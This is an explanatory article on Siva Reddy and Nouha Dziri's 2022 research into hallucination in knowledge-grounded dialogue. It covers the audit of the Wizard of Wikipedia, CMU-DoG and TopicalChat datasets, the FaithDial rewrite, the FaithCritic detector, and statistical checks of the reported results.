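# Siva Reddy's work on hallucination and faithfulness in knowledge-grounded dialogue

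## Chatbots that answer from a text, and what counted as hallucination before 2022

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a chatbot receives a text and should base its reply on it. The text for one turn, often a sentence or a few paragraphs from Wikipedia, is called a knowledge snippet. In 2022 Nouha Dziri, Siva Reddy and their coauthors published two linked papers on why these chatbots stray from the text. The first examined the human conversations used to train them. The second, FaithDial, rewrote one set of those conversations.

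In a 2022 talk, *Improving trust in conversational models through user feedback and knowledge grounding*, Reddy illustrated the problem with an exchange from Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW), a collection of conversations between pairs of paid online workers. One worker, the wizard, has a snippet of text that defines a broken heart as a metaphor for the emotional and sometimes physical pain of great longing. The other, the seeker, asks whether the wizard has ever had a broken heart. The wizard answers that it happened last year, after a breakup with a girlfriend, and that "it was terrible!" The breakup may have been real, but nothing in the snippet supports it. The answer is fine between two people, but it is a bad training example because a chatbot that learns to answer this way will claim personal experiences it never had.

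### Three datasets and their instructions

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, gathered 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Each conversation paired a wizard with a seeker (called an apprentice in the original), and only the wizard saw any text. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program fetched Wikipedia passages that matched the recent conversation and the opening topic, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to the coming reply, or "no sentence used", which wizards chose 6.2% of the time. Dinan and colleagues told wizards not to parrot the text but to present it in a fun and engaging way if they could, and told seekers to be curious and keep the talk fun too. Both sides mixed facts with personal feelings, which Dinan and colleagues reported as a feature of natural discussion,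 not a defect.

Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) introduced CMU-DoG, a dataset of 4,112 conversations about 30 films, in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*. They cut each film's Wikipedia article down to four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three with key scenes, and showed workers a new section every few turns. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document and had to persuade the other to watch the film or skip it, while the other pretended to be interested. In the remaining 1,984, both workers had the document and had to imagine that they had just seen the film and show whether they liked it. The instructions also told workers not to use information "you personally know that is not included there". These requirements conflicted, because workers had to give opinions about a film and a plot summary rarely supplies any.

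*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) describes TopicalChat, a dataset of roughly 11,000 conversations in which the partners have no fixed roles. The conversations cover eight broad topics, such as fashion, politics and sport. Each worker got a reading set of Washington Post articles, Wikipedia introductions and fun facts from Reddit. In two of the four set-ups, both partners read the same material; in the other two, they had different fun facts or different versions of the Wikipedia text. They had to talk for at least 20 turns and state the source of every message. One of the options was "Personal Knowledge", so they were allowed to go outside the text.

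The snippets range from 27 words for WoW to 215 for CMU-DoG and 300 for TopicalChat, according to Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. A reply is quick to check against a 27-word snippet, but a snippet that short gives a wizard very little to say before the conversation moves beyond what it covers.

Developers make a chatbot from such conversations by fine-tuning a language model that has already learned general English from a huge body of text. They continue its training on the new examples, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the reply the human wrote for each snippet and conversation. This training rewards only resemblance to the human reply, so an invented breakup in that reply counts as correct.

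### Supported is not the same as true

In the papers by Dziri, Reddy and their coauthors, hallucination means reply content that the snippet does not support, even if it is true. Faithfulness is the property of a reply whose content all has support in the snippet. (The FaithDial paper also gives a formal definition.) Suppose a snippet with a mistake in it: "Bob Ross was an American painter who died in 2005." The real Ross died in 1995 and also hosted a television show. Four possible replies then fall out like this:

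| | The snippet supports it | The snippet does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "He was an American painter." | "He hosted a television show." |
| False | "He died in 2005." | "He painted the Mona Lisa." |

Only the two replies in the right-hand column are hallucinations. A chatbot can faithfully repeat an error in its source text or hallucinate something true. Elsewhere in AI research, "faithfulness" refers to whether a model's explanation of its answer reflects how it reached that answer.

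*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition of support. Under its framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a source text *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary listener would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The judge first has to spell out what the statement means in its conversation. For example, if a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the judge tests the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this claim, even if the number 25 doesn't appear in it. Rashkin and colleagues left the question of whether *P* is correct to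 separate measures of source quality.

### Labels for replies

The 2022 audit took its main labels from BEGIN, a benchmark Reddy did not work on. Dziri, Rashkin, Tal Linzen and David Reitter developed it while Dziri was working at Google Research, and described it in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (2021). They started from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. After reading 200 replies from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that they had fine-tuned on WoW, they divided the "neither" group into hallucinated, generic and off-topic replies. Raters then judged 8,113 machine-written replies. In the development portion, 33.6% were entailed by the snippet, 32.2% were hallucinated, 27.5% were generic and only 0.6% contradicted the snippet. The models therefore added unsupported information far more often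 than they contradicted the text. These percentages are rough because agreement among the raters was low to moderate (about 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

For human replies, the 2022 audit dropped the off-topic and contradiction labels and added one for partial hallucination. It also made "uncooperative" a label, where BEGIN had scored it separately. The idea of cooperativeness comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers normally follow shared rules, such as being relevant and not misleading the listener. The examples below are all from WoW.

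| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The snippet supports everything in the reply | Snippet: dragons are legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures. The wizard is unsure where they originated but passes this on. |
| Hallucination | The snippet does not support the reply | Snippet: time-travel stories often involve changing history. The wizard names a favourite, *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. |
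| Partial hallucination | The snippet supports only part of the reply | Snippet: love covers many emotional and mental states. The wizard repeats this after agreeing that people portray romance as something impossible. |
| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey any fact | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The snippet supports the reply, but it does not fit the conversation | A seeker who cannot find a job asks what the wizard does. The wizard explains what marketing is for. |

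Under this scheme, opinions, feelings and personal experiences count as hallucinations, though Dziri and colleagues granted in the BEGIN paper that such remarks may be acceptable between people. The label depends on whether a reply is fit for a machine to imitate, not on whether the worker was sincere. A remark such as "I just love ice cream" therefore gets the label even though the worker who wrote it deceived nobody and WoW's call for fun and engaging replies practically invited it.

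A second set of labels keeps opinions apart from unsupported facts. Dziri and colleagues took it for the audit from Verbal Response Modes, a scheme for coding talk that William Stiles set out in 1992. It sorts utterances by what the speaker is doing:

- Disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences: "I think science fiction is an amazing genre."
- Edification offers information that is in principle objective: "Recycling includes items like metal and plastic."
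- Advisement tries to guide the listener: "You should be patient and persistent to succeed."
- Confirmation expresses agreement, disagreement or a shared idea, as when a wizard agrees that love takes in many emotions.
- A question asks for information or guidance: "What is your favorite song?"
- Acknowledgement only signals that the message has arrived: "Mmm. OK."

Each utterance gets a label from each set. The broken-heart reply is a disclosure and a hallucination. In another of Reddy's examples, the snippet lists the publishers of the Harry Potter books, the seeker mentions not having seen the latest films, and the wizard replies that Harry Potter received many awards. That reply is labelled edification and is true, but it is still a hallucination.

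### Repairs to the model

Up to 2021, researchers who wanted to reduce hallucination changed the model or the system around it, but not the training conversations. For example, to give the model better material, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) had the system search Wikipedia in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. A later survey, *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), describes one of the search methods, in which a pair of encoders turns the conversation and each document into lists of numbers and the system scores how well they match. In the WoW tests, the system passed the five best documents to the model that writes the reply. Shuster and colleagues found significantly less hallucination and no loss of conversational ability. However, they were concerned with factual inaccuracy rather than departures from a given snippet, and a model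 can ignore the right passage even when it receives it. Reddy also said in his talk that models with retrieved text still hallucinate.

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, tried to teach the model the difference between faithful and chatty replies. The audit calls their system CTRL, after an earlier method for steering text. Before training they scored every human reply in WoW in three ways:

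- whether it contained a first-person singular pronoun such as "I";
- what share of its words also appeared in the snippet (high, medium or low);
- whether an automatic classifier judged that the snippet entailed it.

They put these scores in front of each training example as special markers, so that the model learned which style went with which marker. When the chatbot answered, they always set the markers to no first person, high overlap and entailed. With Google's T5 as the base model, the average human rating for faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. Some of the faithfulness came from copying. One seeker asked when a chemist had made a Chanel perfume, and the controlled model returned the whole snippet, which was about flappers and the liberated spirit of the 1920s.

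The same paper contains early evidence of problems in the data. By its automatic measures, 44% of WoW's training replies were in the first person, and the snippet entailed only 23% of the replies. Rashkin and colleagues considered training on the well-supported replies alone, but that would have discarded most of the dataset. They also judged new data too costly to collect, so they used the markers instead.

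DoHA, short for document headed attention, gives a model separate attention steps for the conversation and the document. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input as it writes each word, and a standard model applies it to the conversation and document together. Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation*, added DoHA to BART, an existing pretrained model. On CMU-DoG this raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with the human reply, from 16.91 to 20.90. The gain is poor evidence of faithfulness, because where the human made something up, a model scores well by making up something similar. Human judges, who picked the reply that used the document and fitted the conversation, preferred DoHA in 34.4% of comparisons on CMU-DoG and plain BART in 23.3%, with the rest undecided. On WoW they saw no advantage.

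Prabhumoye and colleagues also read 60 replies that a simpler version of their model gave on CMU-DoG. Of the 52 that suited the conversation, about nine in ten matched the human reference in whether they used the document, and in half of them neither the model nor the human had used it. The sample was small and not random (they chose replies with limited overlap with the reference), so it is weak evidence of how common unsupported replies are in CMU-DoG as a whole. It does suggest that the model was learning from people when not to use the document. Prabhumoye and colleagues regarded the human replies that didn't use the document as ordinary opinions, experiences and follow-up questions, and thought the automatic scores underrated their model.

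*Neural Path Hunter*, an earlier paper by Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), corrects replies from chatbots that draw on a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which links join named things, such as a film and its director. The typical error in these systems was a wrong name. After the chatbot writes a reply, the method flags doubtful names and searches the nearby part of the graph for the right ones. It improved on GPT-2 by a relative 20.35% on FeQA, a measure of faithfulness based on question answering. The method needs a graph that matches the conversation, which many applications lack, and it can't correct an invented feeling, because there is no name to replace.

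Dziri was then a doctoral student of Osmar Zaiane at the University of Alberta. Reddy is an assistant professor of computer science and linguistics at McGill University and a core member of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, according to Mila's *Siva Reddy* page. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford until 2019. According to McGill NLP's *People* page, he hosted Dziri as an intern from May 2021, around the time BEGIN first appeared, and that summer also hosted Sivan Milton, another coauthor of the audit and FaithDial. Dziri is first author of both papers and Reddy is last author, a position which in this field usually goes to the senior researcher. In her thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), Dziri says she ran all the experiments it reports and names Reddy as one of two mentors whose guidance was critical to her research.

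## The 2022 audit of the datasets and the models trained on them

In an audit published at the NAACL conference in July 2022, Dziri and colleagues examined whether hallucination comes from the datasets or from the models. They had people label human replies from WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, then fine-tuned three chatbots on each dataset and had some of the same people label the chatbots' replies.

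### Who judged the replies, and how well they agreed

Two students with a background in linguistics did the most careful part of the labelling. They discussed the labels at length with Dziri and colleagues, explained their labels for 50 replies in writing, and judged 200 randomly chosen replies from the training portion of each dataset. For WoW, Dziri and colleagues had first dropped all replies for which the wizard had picked no Wikipedia sentence. This favours the dataset, because those replies had no chosen sentence to be faithful to.

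To check the result on a larger sample, Dziri and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 4,000 WoW replies. They left CMU-DoG and TopicalChat out of this round because checking replies against long snippets is slow and expensive. Applicants had to live in the United States or Canada, correctly answer 14 questions about the labels, and get through a trial batch of about 50 tasks. Four workers did all the labeling for about $18 to $20 an hour, and the researchers inspected their work daily.

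The workers answered a chain of short questions instead of choosing from a list of labels. They first decided whether the reply contained anything that the evidence did not support. If it did, they identified the unsupported material as an experience, an opinion, a feeling, a fact or something else, and noted whether the reply also contained supported material. If it did not, they decided whether the reply was faithful or generic and, if it was faithful, whether it fit the conversation. They did not have to judge whether the reply was true.

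Dziri and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that judges would reach by luck:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is how often the judges agreed, and *C* is how often they would have agreed if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the labels for support, the two linguists scored 0.89 for WoW, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for TopicalChat. With the mix of labels they used on WoW, *C* is about 0.29, so a kappa of 0.89 means that they agreed on roughly 92% of the replies. (This percentage is calculated from the published figures; Dziri and colleagues don't report it.) Agreement on speech acts was lower, at 0.78, 0.78 and 0.72. For the crowd workers, Dziri and colleagues had three people judge the same 500 replies, and got 0.75 for support and 0.61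 for speech acts.

These scores are good for this kind of task and show that the judges applied the definitions consistently. But the linguists had learned those definitions from the same people, so outsiders might apply them differently.

### Most human replies went beyond the snippet

The linguists labelled the human replies as follows, in percent. The percentages for generic replies come from *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), which reprinted the breakdown.

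| Label | WoW | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| **All hallucination** | **62.0** | **66.5** | **63.9** |
| Entailment, cooperative | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The totals are similar, but the datasets differ in the kind of hallucination they contain. WoW's wizards usually used some of the snippet in the reply and then added to it. In CMU-DoG, replies that strayed from the document nearly always ignored it entirely.

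With only 200 replies per dataset, each total has a margin of error of about 7 points. The samples therefore support "more than half" for all three datasets, and "more than 60%" a little less strongly. The crowd workers' figure for WoW was higher, at 74.4%. Dziri and colleagues took this as confirmation that the result holds on a larger sample. It does confirm that, but the 12-point gap is too big to attribute to chance. The workers probably counted more things as unsupported than the linguists did. When Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues had WoW relabelled for FaithDial, the figure was 71.4%.

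Rashkin and colleagues, working outside the group, had a separate team of raters judge 200 human replies from WoW's test portion for their study of attribution. The raters found only 15.6% of them fully supported. The sample contained only replies to turns with a question in them, and seekers often ask about the wizard's own life ("have you ever been there?"), so the figure probably understates support in the dataset as a whole. The rate depends on the raters and the replies sampled, but in every count most of WoW's human replies contain something the snippet does not support.

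The headline figure of more than 60% includes replies that contain no false statements. Disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences, made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in WoW, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. If those shares apply to the overall rates, only about 25 to 30% of all replies in each dataset were hallucinated in some other way. Many of these offered facts from outside the snippet, which could be true or false, and others asked irrelevant questions or went along with a partner's unsupported claim. In one published example, the snippet describes science fiction as a "literature of ideas" and the wizard recommends *Fringe*, a real television show, as incredibly well written, which may be good advice.

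### What the chatbots did with this training

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL. GPT-2 received the snippet and the conversation as a single sequence of text, with no added mechanism to keep its responses close to the source. They used the public version of DoHA for CMU-DoG and trained new versions for the other two datasets. They rebuilt CTRL on top of GPT-2 after several discussions with its developers, who had not released their code.

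All three chatbots generated their replies by nucleus sampling. At each step, the chatbot ranks the possible next words, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a set total (here 0.6), and picks one of those at random. The two linguists then judged 200 replies from each chatbot on each dataset, 1,800 in all.

One WoW conversation shows the differences between the models. The snippet defines cinematography, and the seeker asks what the chatbot thinks about it. GPT-2 responded that it was studying cinematography in school and had been doing photography for over 15 years. DoHA responded that it enjoyed "the science and art of motion-picture photography", which the linguists labelled a partial hallucination. CTRL repeated almost the entire definition, including the parts about film stock and electromagnetic radiation, and ended with "What about you?"

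The table gives the percentage of replies that the linguists labelled as hallucinations, full or partial, with the percentage of uncooperative replies in brackets.

| Replies written by | WoW | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0 (8.5) | 66.5 (4.1) | 63.9 (0.5) |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 (3.6) | 81.5 (5.5) | 79.0 (5.0) |
| DoHA | 68.5 (7.1) | 72.5 (5.0) | 78.0 (5.0) |
| CTRL | 36.0 (42.0) | 67.0 (17.0) | 65.2 (20.7) |

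Dziri and colleagues mistakenly wrote that GPT-2 amplified *full* hallucination on WoW by 19.2%. That figure is the rise in the overall hallucination rate, which went up 19.2 percentage points, from 62.0% to 81.2%. Full hallucination rose much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial hallucination fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. The wizards often embellished the snippet, but about two-thirds of GPT-2's replies used nothing from it.

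The number in brackets shows that CTRL's 36.0% on WoW is less of a success than it looks. CTRL's markers ask for high word overlap with the snippet, and the easiest way to achieve that is to copy. Dziri and colleagues measured copying with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Against the snippet, CTRL's WoW replies scored 51.3, compared with 36.1 for the human replies and 27.0 for GPT-2's. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies repeated large pieces of the snippet, or all of it, whatever the seeker had said. Only 19.5% of its replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human wizards' replies.

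On the other two datasets, CTRL raised uncooperative replies to 17.0% and 20.7%, but hallucination stayed at about the human level. The length of the snippets may explain this. A 300-word text contains so many common words that a reply can overlap with it heavily without using its content, and Dziri reports in her thesis that automatic measures of support, including classifiers like the one behind CTRL's "entailed" marker, work worse on long sources.

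The chatbots also hallucinated in different ways. GPT-2 and DoHA mostly produced personal disclosure, and more of it than people did. CTRL, which had learned to avoid the word "I", mostly made unsupported factual claims. These may be worse for someone who wants information, because a plausible claim about the world is harder to discount than a chatbot's claim to love surfing.

### Is the amplification real?

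Dziri and colleagues concluded that models "not only hallucinate but also amplify hallucinations", including models designed to reduce the problem. In the body of the paper they make one exception, for CTRL on WoW. They published no significance tests, but anyone can work one out roughly from their table. For two groups of 200 replies with hallucination rates *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference is

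√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/200 + *q*(1 − *q*)/200 ]

For GPT-2 on WoW, *p* is 0.62 and *q* is 0.812, which gives 0.044, or 4.4 points. The rise of 19.2 points is more than four times as large. The same calculation for all nine comparisons gives the results below, in percentage points, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Change from the human rate | WoW | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +19.2 (11 to 28) | +15.0 (7 to 23) | +15.1 (6 to 24) |
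| DoHA | +6.5 (−3 to 16) | +6.0 (−3 to 15) | +14.1 (5 to 23) |
| CTRL | −26.0 (−35 to −17) | +0.5 (−9 to 10) | +1.3 (−8 to 11) |

GPT-2 clearly hallucinated more than people on all three datasets, and DoHA did on TopicalChat. Each of these four increases is more than three standard errors, so they hold up even after allowing for nine comparisons. DoHA's increases on WoW and CMU-DoG may well be real, since both are in the same direction, but the samples are too small to establish them. CTRL hallucinated much less than people on WoW, and its increases of 0.5 and 1.3 points on the other two datasets are indistinguishable from no change. Only one of the six results for models built to stay close to the text, DoHA on TopicalChat, therefore supports the claim that these models also amplify hallucination.

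Another problem is that the human replies came from the training portion of each dataset and the model replies from the test portion. The calculation above cannot correct for any difference between the two. Dziri adds in her thesis that the WoW test conversations were on topics absent from the training data. The new topics probably mattered little, because Rashkin and colleagues found, in the paper that introduced CTRL, that a classifier judged 34.2% of plain GPT-2's replies to be entailed on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. Still, labelling the human replies from the same test conversations would have removed the doubt.

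That 34.2% is higher than the 23% for WoW's human training replies, so by this measure GPT-2 was more faithful than the people it learned from. This was true even though Rashkin and colleagues sampled its replies with the same 0.6 setting as the audit. Automatic scores are weak evidence here, since Dziri found that such classifiers tend to mistake shared wording for support. But human raters found the same pattern in another model. In the attribution study, Rashkin and colleagues reported that 39.8% of replies from a T5 model fine-tuned on WoW were fully supported, against 15.6% of human replies.

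These ratings concern a different model and only turns that followed a question, so they don't overturn the audit's result for GPT-2. They do show that models trained on WoW aren't always less faithful than WoW's wizards. Some models amplified hallucination under some conditions, but the audit can't establish which conditions matter.

### Four conjectures about the models

Dziri and colleagues suggested four reasons why a model might do worse than its training data. They tested none of them.

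Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts each word of a reply from the preceding words a human wrote. When it answers a real user, it predicts from the words it has already generated, so an early error affects the rest of the reply. Once GPT-2 had begun a sentence about being in school for cinematography, the natural continuation was more invented biography.

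Another possible cause is maximum-likelihood training on noisy data. Training penalises the model by −log *p* for each word, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word the human wrote. The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to every reply in the data, including those that have nothing to do with the snippet. Researchers on automatic summarisation had already seen this make models unstable. If this conjecture is right, the data and the model are jointly responsible, because the same penalty would do little harm if the replies were clean.

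Dziri and colleagues conjectured that sampling also adds errors, because a model given a snippet often assigns the highest probability to the correct reply but then produces a different one when words are drawn at random. This would be the easiest of the four to check, by rerunning the same trained models and always taking the most probable word, but they report results for only one sampling setting.

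Their last candidate explanation is bias from pre-training. Before fine-tuning, these models learned from internet text full of people talking about themselves and stating facts without a supplied source. A few hours of fine-tuning on WoW (an hour and a half for GPT-2) may not override those patterns.

### What it would take to answer the title's question

Dziri and colleagues covered only English, and they say in their statement of limitations that they did not investigate the root causes of hallucination in the models. Their results still partly answer the question in the paper's title, because they show that model design matters a great deal. With the same WoW training data, the hallucination rate ranged from 36.0% for CTRL to 81.2% for GPT-2, even though CTRL was itself GPT-2 with markers added.

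About the datasets, the audit established only that they contain unsupported replies. Showing that these replies cause the chatbots' hallucinations would require training the same model on different data while keeping everything else the same. Comparing the three datasets can't show this, because their human hallucination rates are within 5 points of one another and they differ in many other ways, such as snippet length.

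Rashkin and colleagues had already run a small experiment on the effect of training data, in an appendix to the CTRL paper. They trained T5 on only the roughly 12,000 WoW replies that scored well on all three measures behind CTRL's markers. On familiar topics, the entailment classifier judged 91.9% of this model's replies to be entailed, compared with 45.1% for the same model trained on all the replies. The large difference is good evidence that the data matter, but poor evidence of how much faithfulness a person would see in the replies, because the same classifier had helped to choose the training data and no human judged the output. In FaithDial, Dziri, Reddy and their coauthors rewrote WoW's unsupported replies, retrained models on the new version, and made the comparison with human judges.

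## FaithDial, the rewritten dataset, and what training on it changed

FaithDial covers only part of WoW, where ten paid workers rewrote most of the wizards' replies. Dziri, Reddy and their coauthors published the dataset in December 2022.

### The formal definition and a reply that fails it

Dziri and colleagues define faithfulness with the idea of semantic consequence from logic. Let *K* be the set of facts in the snippet and *u* the reply. The reply is faithful if

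there is a non-empty Γ ⊆ *K* such that Γ ⊨ *u*

The symbol ⊨ means that in no possible situation are all the facts in Γ true and *u* false. A reply may therefore rest on one fact or on several, but it has to rest on something. (Picking out a subset makes no logical difference, because if part of the snippet entails the reply, the whole snippet does too.)

In the paper's main example, a seeker who would love to surf but is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet describes surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. WoW's wizard claims to love surfing. FaithDial's wizard says it can't surf, adds "I'm just your virtual bot!", sympathises about the sharks, and then paraphrases the snippet. Only the paraphrase follows from the snippet, which would be just as true if the speaker were a human surfer, so the example reply is unfaithful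 by the formal definition.

The annotation rules are looser than the definition. They treat the wizard as a bot from the start and require it to:

- give only information that the snippet supports;
- put it conversationally, with follow-up questions and invitations to share an opinion;
- admit ignorance when the snippet lacks the answer, and then carry on with what the snippet does contain.

The last rule covers the remark about being a bot, and a footnote covers the sympathy. In the footnote, Dziri and colleagues ask for phrases such as "I'm sorry about ..." when a seeker mentions a very unfortunate event. In an appendix on paraphrasing, they also accept information that a reader could infer from the seeker's words or from common sense. They even accept inferring "She did not finish all of her work" from "She finished some of her work", although it doesn't logically follow, because someone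 who finished everything also finished some of it.

In practice, anything the wizard tells the seeker about the topic must come from the snippet, but sympathy, follow-up questions and admissions of ignorance need not. This is a sensible standard for a chatbot, but it affects how FaithDial's faithfulness figures should be read.

### How the workers rewrote WoW

Dziri and colleagues edited existing conversations because correcting a reply is faster than writing a new one, and because a hallucinated and a faithful version of the same turn make a useful training pair. After a pilot study, they chose WoW over CMU-DoG and TopicalChat because its snippets are short and its wizards usually used at least part of them, which left editors with text they could reuse. They kept only conversations that included a snippet and were started by the seeker. Of these, they used all the validation and test conversations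 but, because of their budget, only 44% of the training conversations.

The workers had to pass a 20-question test and a pilot round. They earned about $17 to $18 an hour, and a linguistics student checked around ten tasks per worker each day. For each reply, the workers answered much the same chain of questions as in the audit and noted whether a question or opinion from the seeker had prompted any unsupported material. They then edited the reply according to the resulting label.

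| Original reply | What the worker did |
|---|---|
| Full or partial hallucination | Replaced the unsupported material with something from the snippet. If the snippet could not answer the seeker, the new reply admitted this and offered the snippet's content instead. |
| Generic | Added content from the snippet |
| Uncooperative | Made the reply fit the conversation while keeping it faithful |
| Faithful and cooperative | Left it alone, apart from small corrections |

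The small corrections fixed grammar and typing errors, according to the dataset's official Hugging Face page, *A Faithful Benchmark for Information-Seeking Dialogue*. The page also shows how the dataset stores each original reply next to its replacement.

Workers could not copy stretches of the snippet, and software checked that they didn't. Copying is the easy way to be faithful, as CTRL had shown, but chatbots trained on copied replies would have learned to recite. FaithDial's replies share about the same proportion of their words with the snippet as WoW's do, but in shorter runs. This makes them more abstractive (restating the source in other words) and less extractive (repeating its wording).

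The seeker's next line might not fit a new reply. In the original surfing conversation, the seeker next asked where the wizard liked to surf. The worker changed this to ask whether there are waves outside the ocean, and the next snippet happens to explain that surfing waves also occur in lakes and rivers. Real users do not choose questions to suit the next snippet, so edits like this may have made FaithDial's conversations easier than real ones.

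FaithDial has 5,649 dialogues and 50,761 utterances. Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the seeker's turns. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and by majority vote found 94.4% faithful and 5.6% hallucinated, with a margin of error of about 2 points. In WoW, 20.9% of replies were faithful.

A linguist also read 400 replies from 45 dialogues and found that 48% of the dialogues included something the wizard could not answer from the snippet. When the wizard admitted not knowing something, it was responding to a factual question about the topic in half of the cases, a personal question in 30%, and an opinion in 20%. FaithDial therefore gives a chatbot many training examples of admitting that it doesn't know a fact, as well as reminders that it is a bot.

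### FaithCritic

The workers' labels also provided training data for a hallucination detector. The resulting dataset, FaithCritic, contains 14,000 WoW replies labelled as hallucinations and 20,000 faithful replies, some original to WoW and the rest newly edited. Dziri and colleagues used the dataset to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to predict whether a reply is faithful to its snippet. The classifier is also called FaithCritic, or the critic.

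The critic scored 71.6 on BEGIN, which was not used to train it. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 12.8 points over existing datasets for dialogue coherence, which is the critic's lead over a classifier trained on DECODE (58.8), a collection of conversations in which speakers contradict themselves. A classifier trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, scored higher, at 61.1, so the critic's gain over the best alternative is 10.5 points.

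The critic's score of 71.6 is hard to judge in absolute terms because it is labelled F1 in the abstract and accuracy in the results table. In BEGIN's final version, described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), 70.1% of the replies contain unsupported material and another 6.4% are generic. If 71.6 is accuracy on that version, a program that rejected every reply would do about as well. If it is F1 averaged over faithful and unfaithful replies, the critic did far better than such a program, which would have an F1 of zero on the faithful replies.

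### Training with good and bad replies

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only the reply it should imitate. Dziri and colleagues added a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which also teaches the model to tell that reply apart from hallucinated ones. The model turns the conversation and snippet into a list of numbers **c**, and each candidate reply into a list **x**. The product **c**·**x** is a score for how well the two match. The loss is

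*L* = −log [ exp(**c**·**x**⁺) / Σ exp(**c**·**x**′) ]

where **x**⁺ is the faithful reply and the sum runs over all the candidates, including up to eight hallucinated ones.

Suppose the faithful reply scores 2 and two hallucinated replies score 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the faithful reply's share of the total is 7.39/11.11, or 67%, and the loss is 0.41. If the first hallucinated reply scored 3 instead of 1, the faithful reply's share would fall to 26% and the loss would rise to 1.35. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which raises the faithful reply's score relative to the others.

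Some of the hallucinated candidates are the wizards' own original replies. To get more, Dziri and colleagues replaced verbs in the snippet with other verbs, or names with other names of the same type, so that a concert tour that opened in Montreal might now open in Toronto. They then used a model fine-tuned on WoW to generate replies from the altered snippet. They had found by inspection, when using the same method for BEGIN, that such replies are usually hallucinations with respect to the real snippet. The replies are also hard examples to learn from, because they stay on topic and may be wrong in only one detail.

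### The same model on two datasets

For the main comparison, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on WoW and, separately, on FaithDial. They tested both versions on FaithDial's test conversations, with three people judging each of 200 replies per model. The judges found hallucination in 55.8% of replies from the WoW version and 23.2% from the FaithDial version. That drop of 32.6 points is far too large to be chance, with a 95% range of 24 to 42 points by the same rough calculation as for the audit. The critic's figure fell from 46.5% to 4.3%, so its estimate of the remaining hallucination was much lower than the judges'.

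The audit lacked this comparison, which shows that the training data have a large effect. The test conversations favoured FaithDial because the same group of workers had edited both them and the training replies. But the rate also fell by about half on WoW's original test conversations, from 48.0% to 24.2%. WoW's training set is about three times as large as FaithDial's, which, if anything, should have helped the model trained on WoW. In his 2022 talk, Reddy presented the result as a matter of data quality versus quantity.

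The table gives the human judgements for all the versions of T5. CTRL is the method with markers from the audit. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, on the theory that these are the noisy ones. The last three columns are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Training data and method | Hallucination | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
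| WoW, plain T5 | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| WoW, CTRL | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| WoW, loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial, plain T5 | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| WoW, then FaithDial | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
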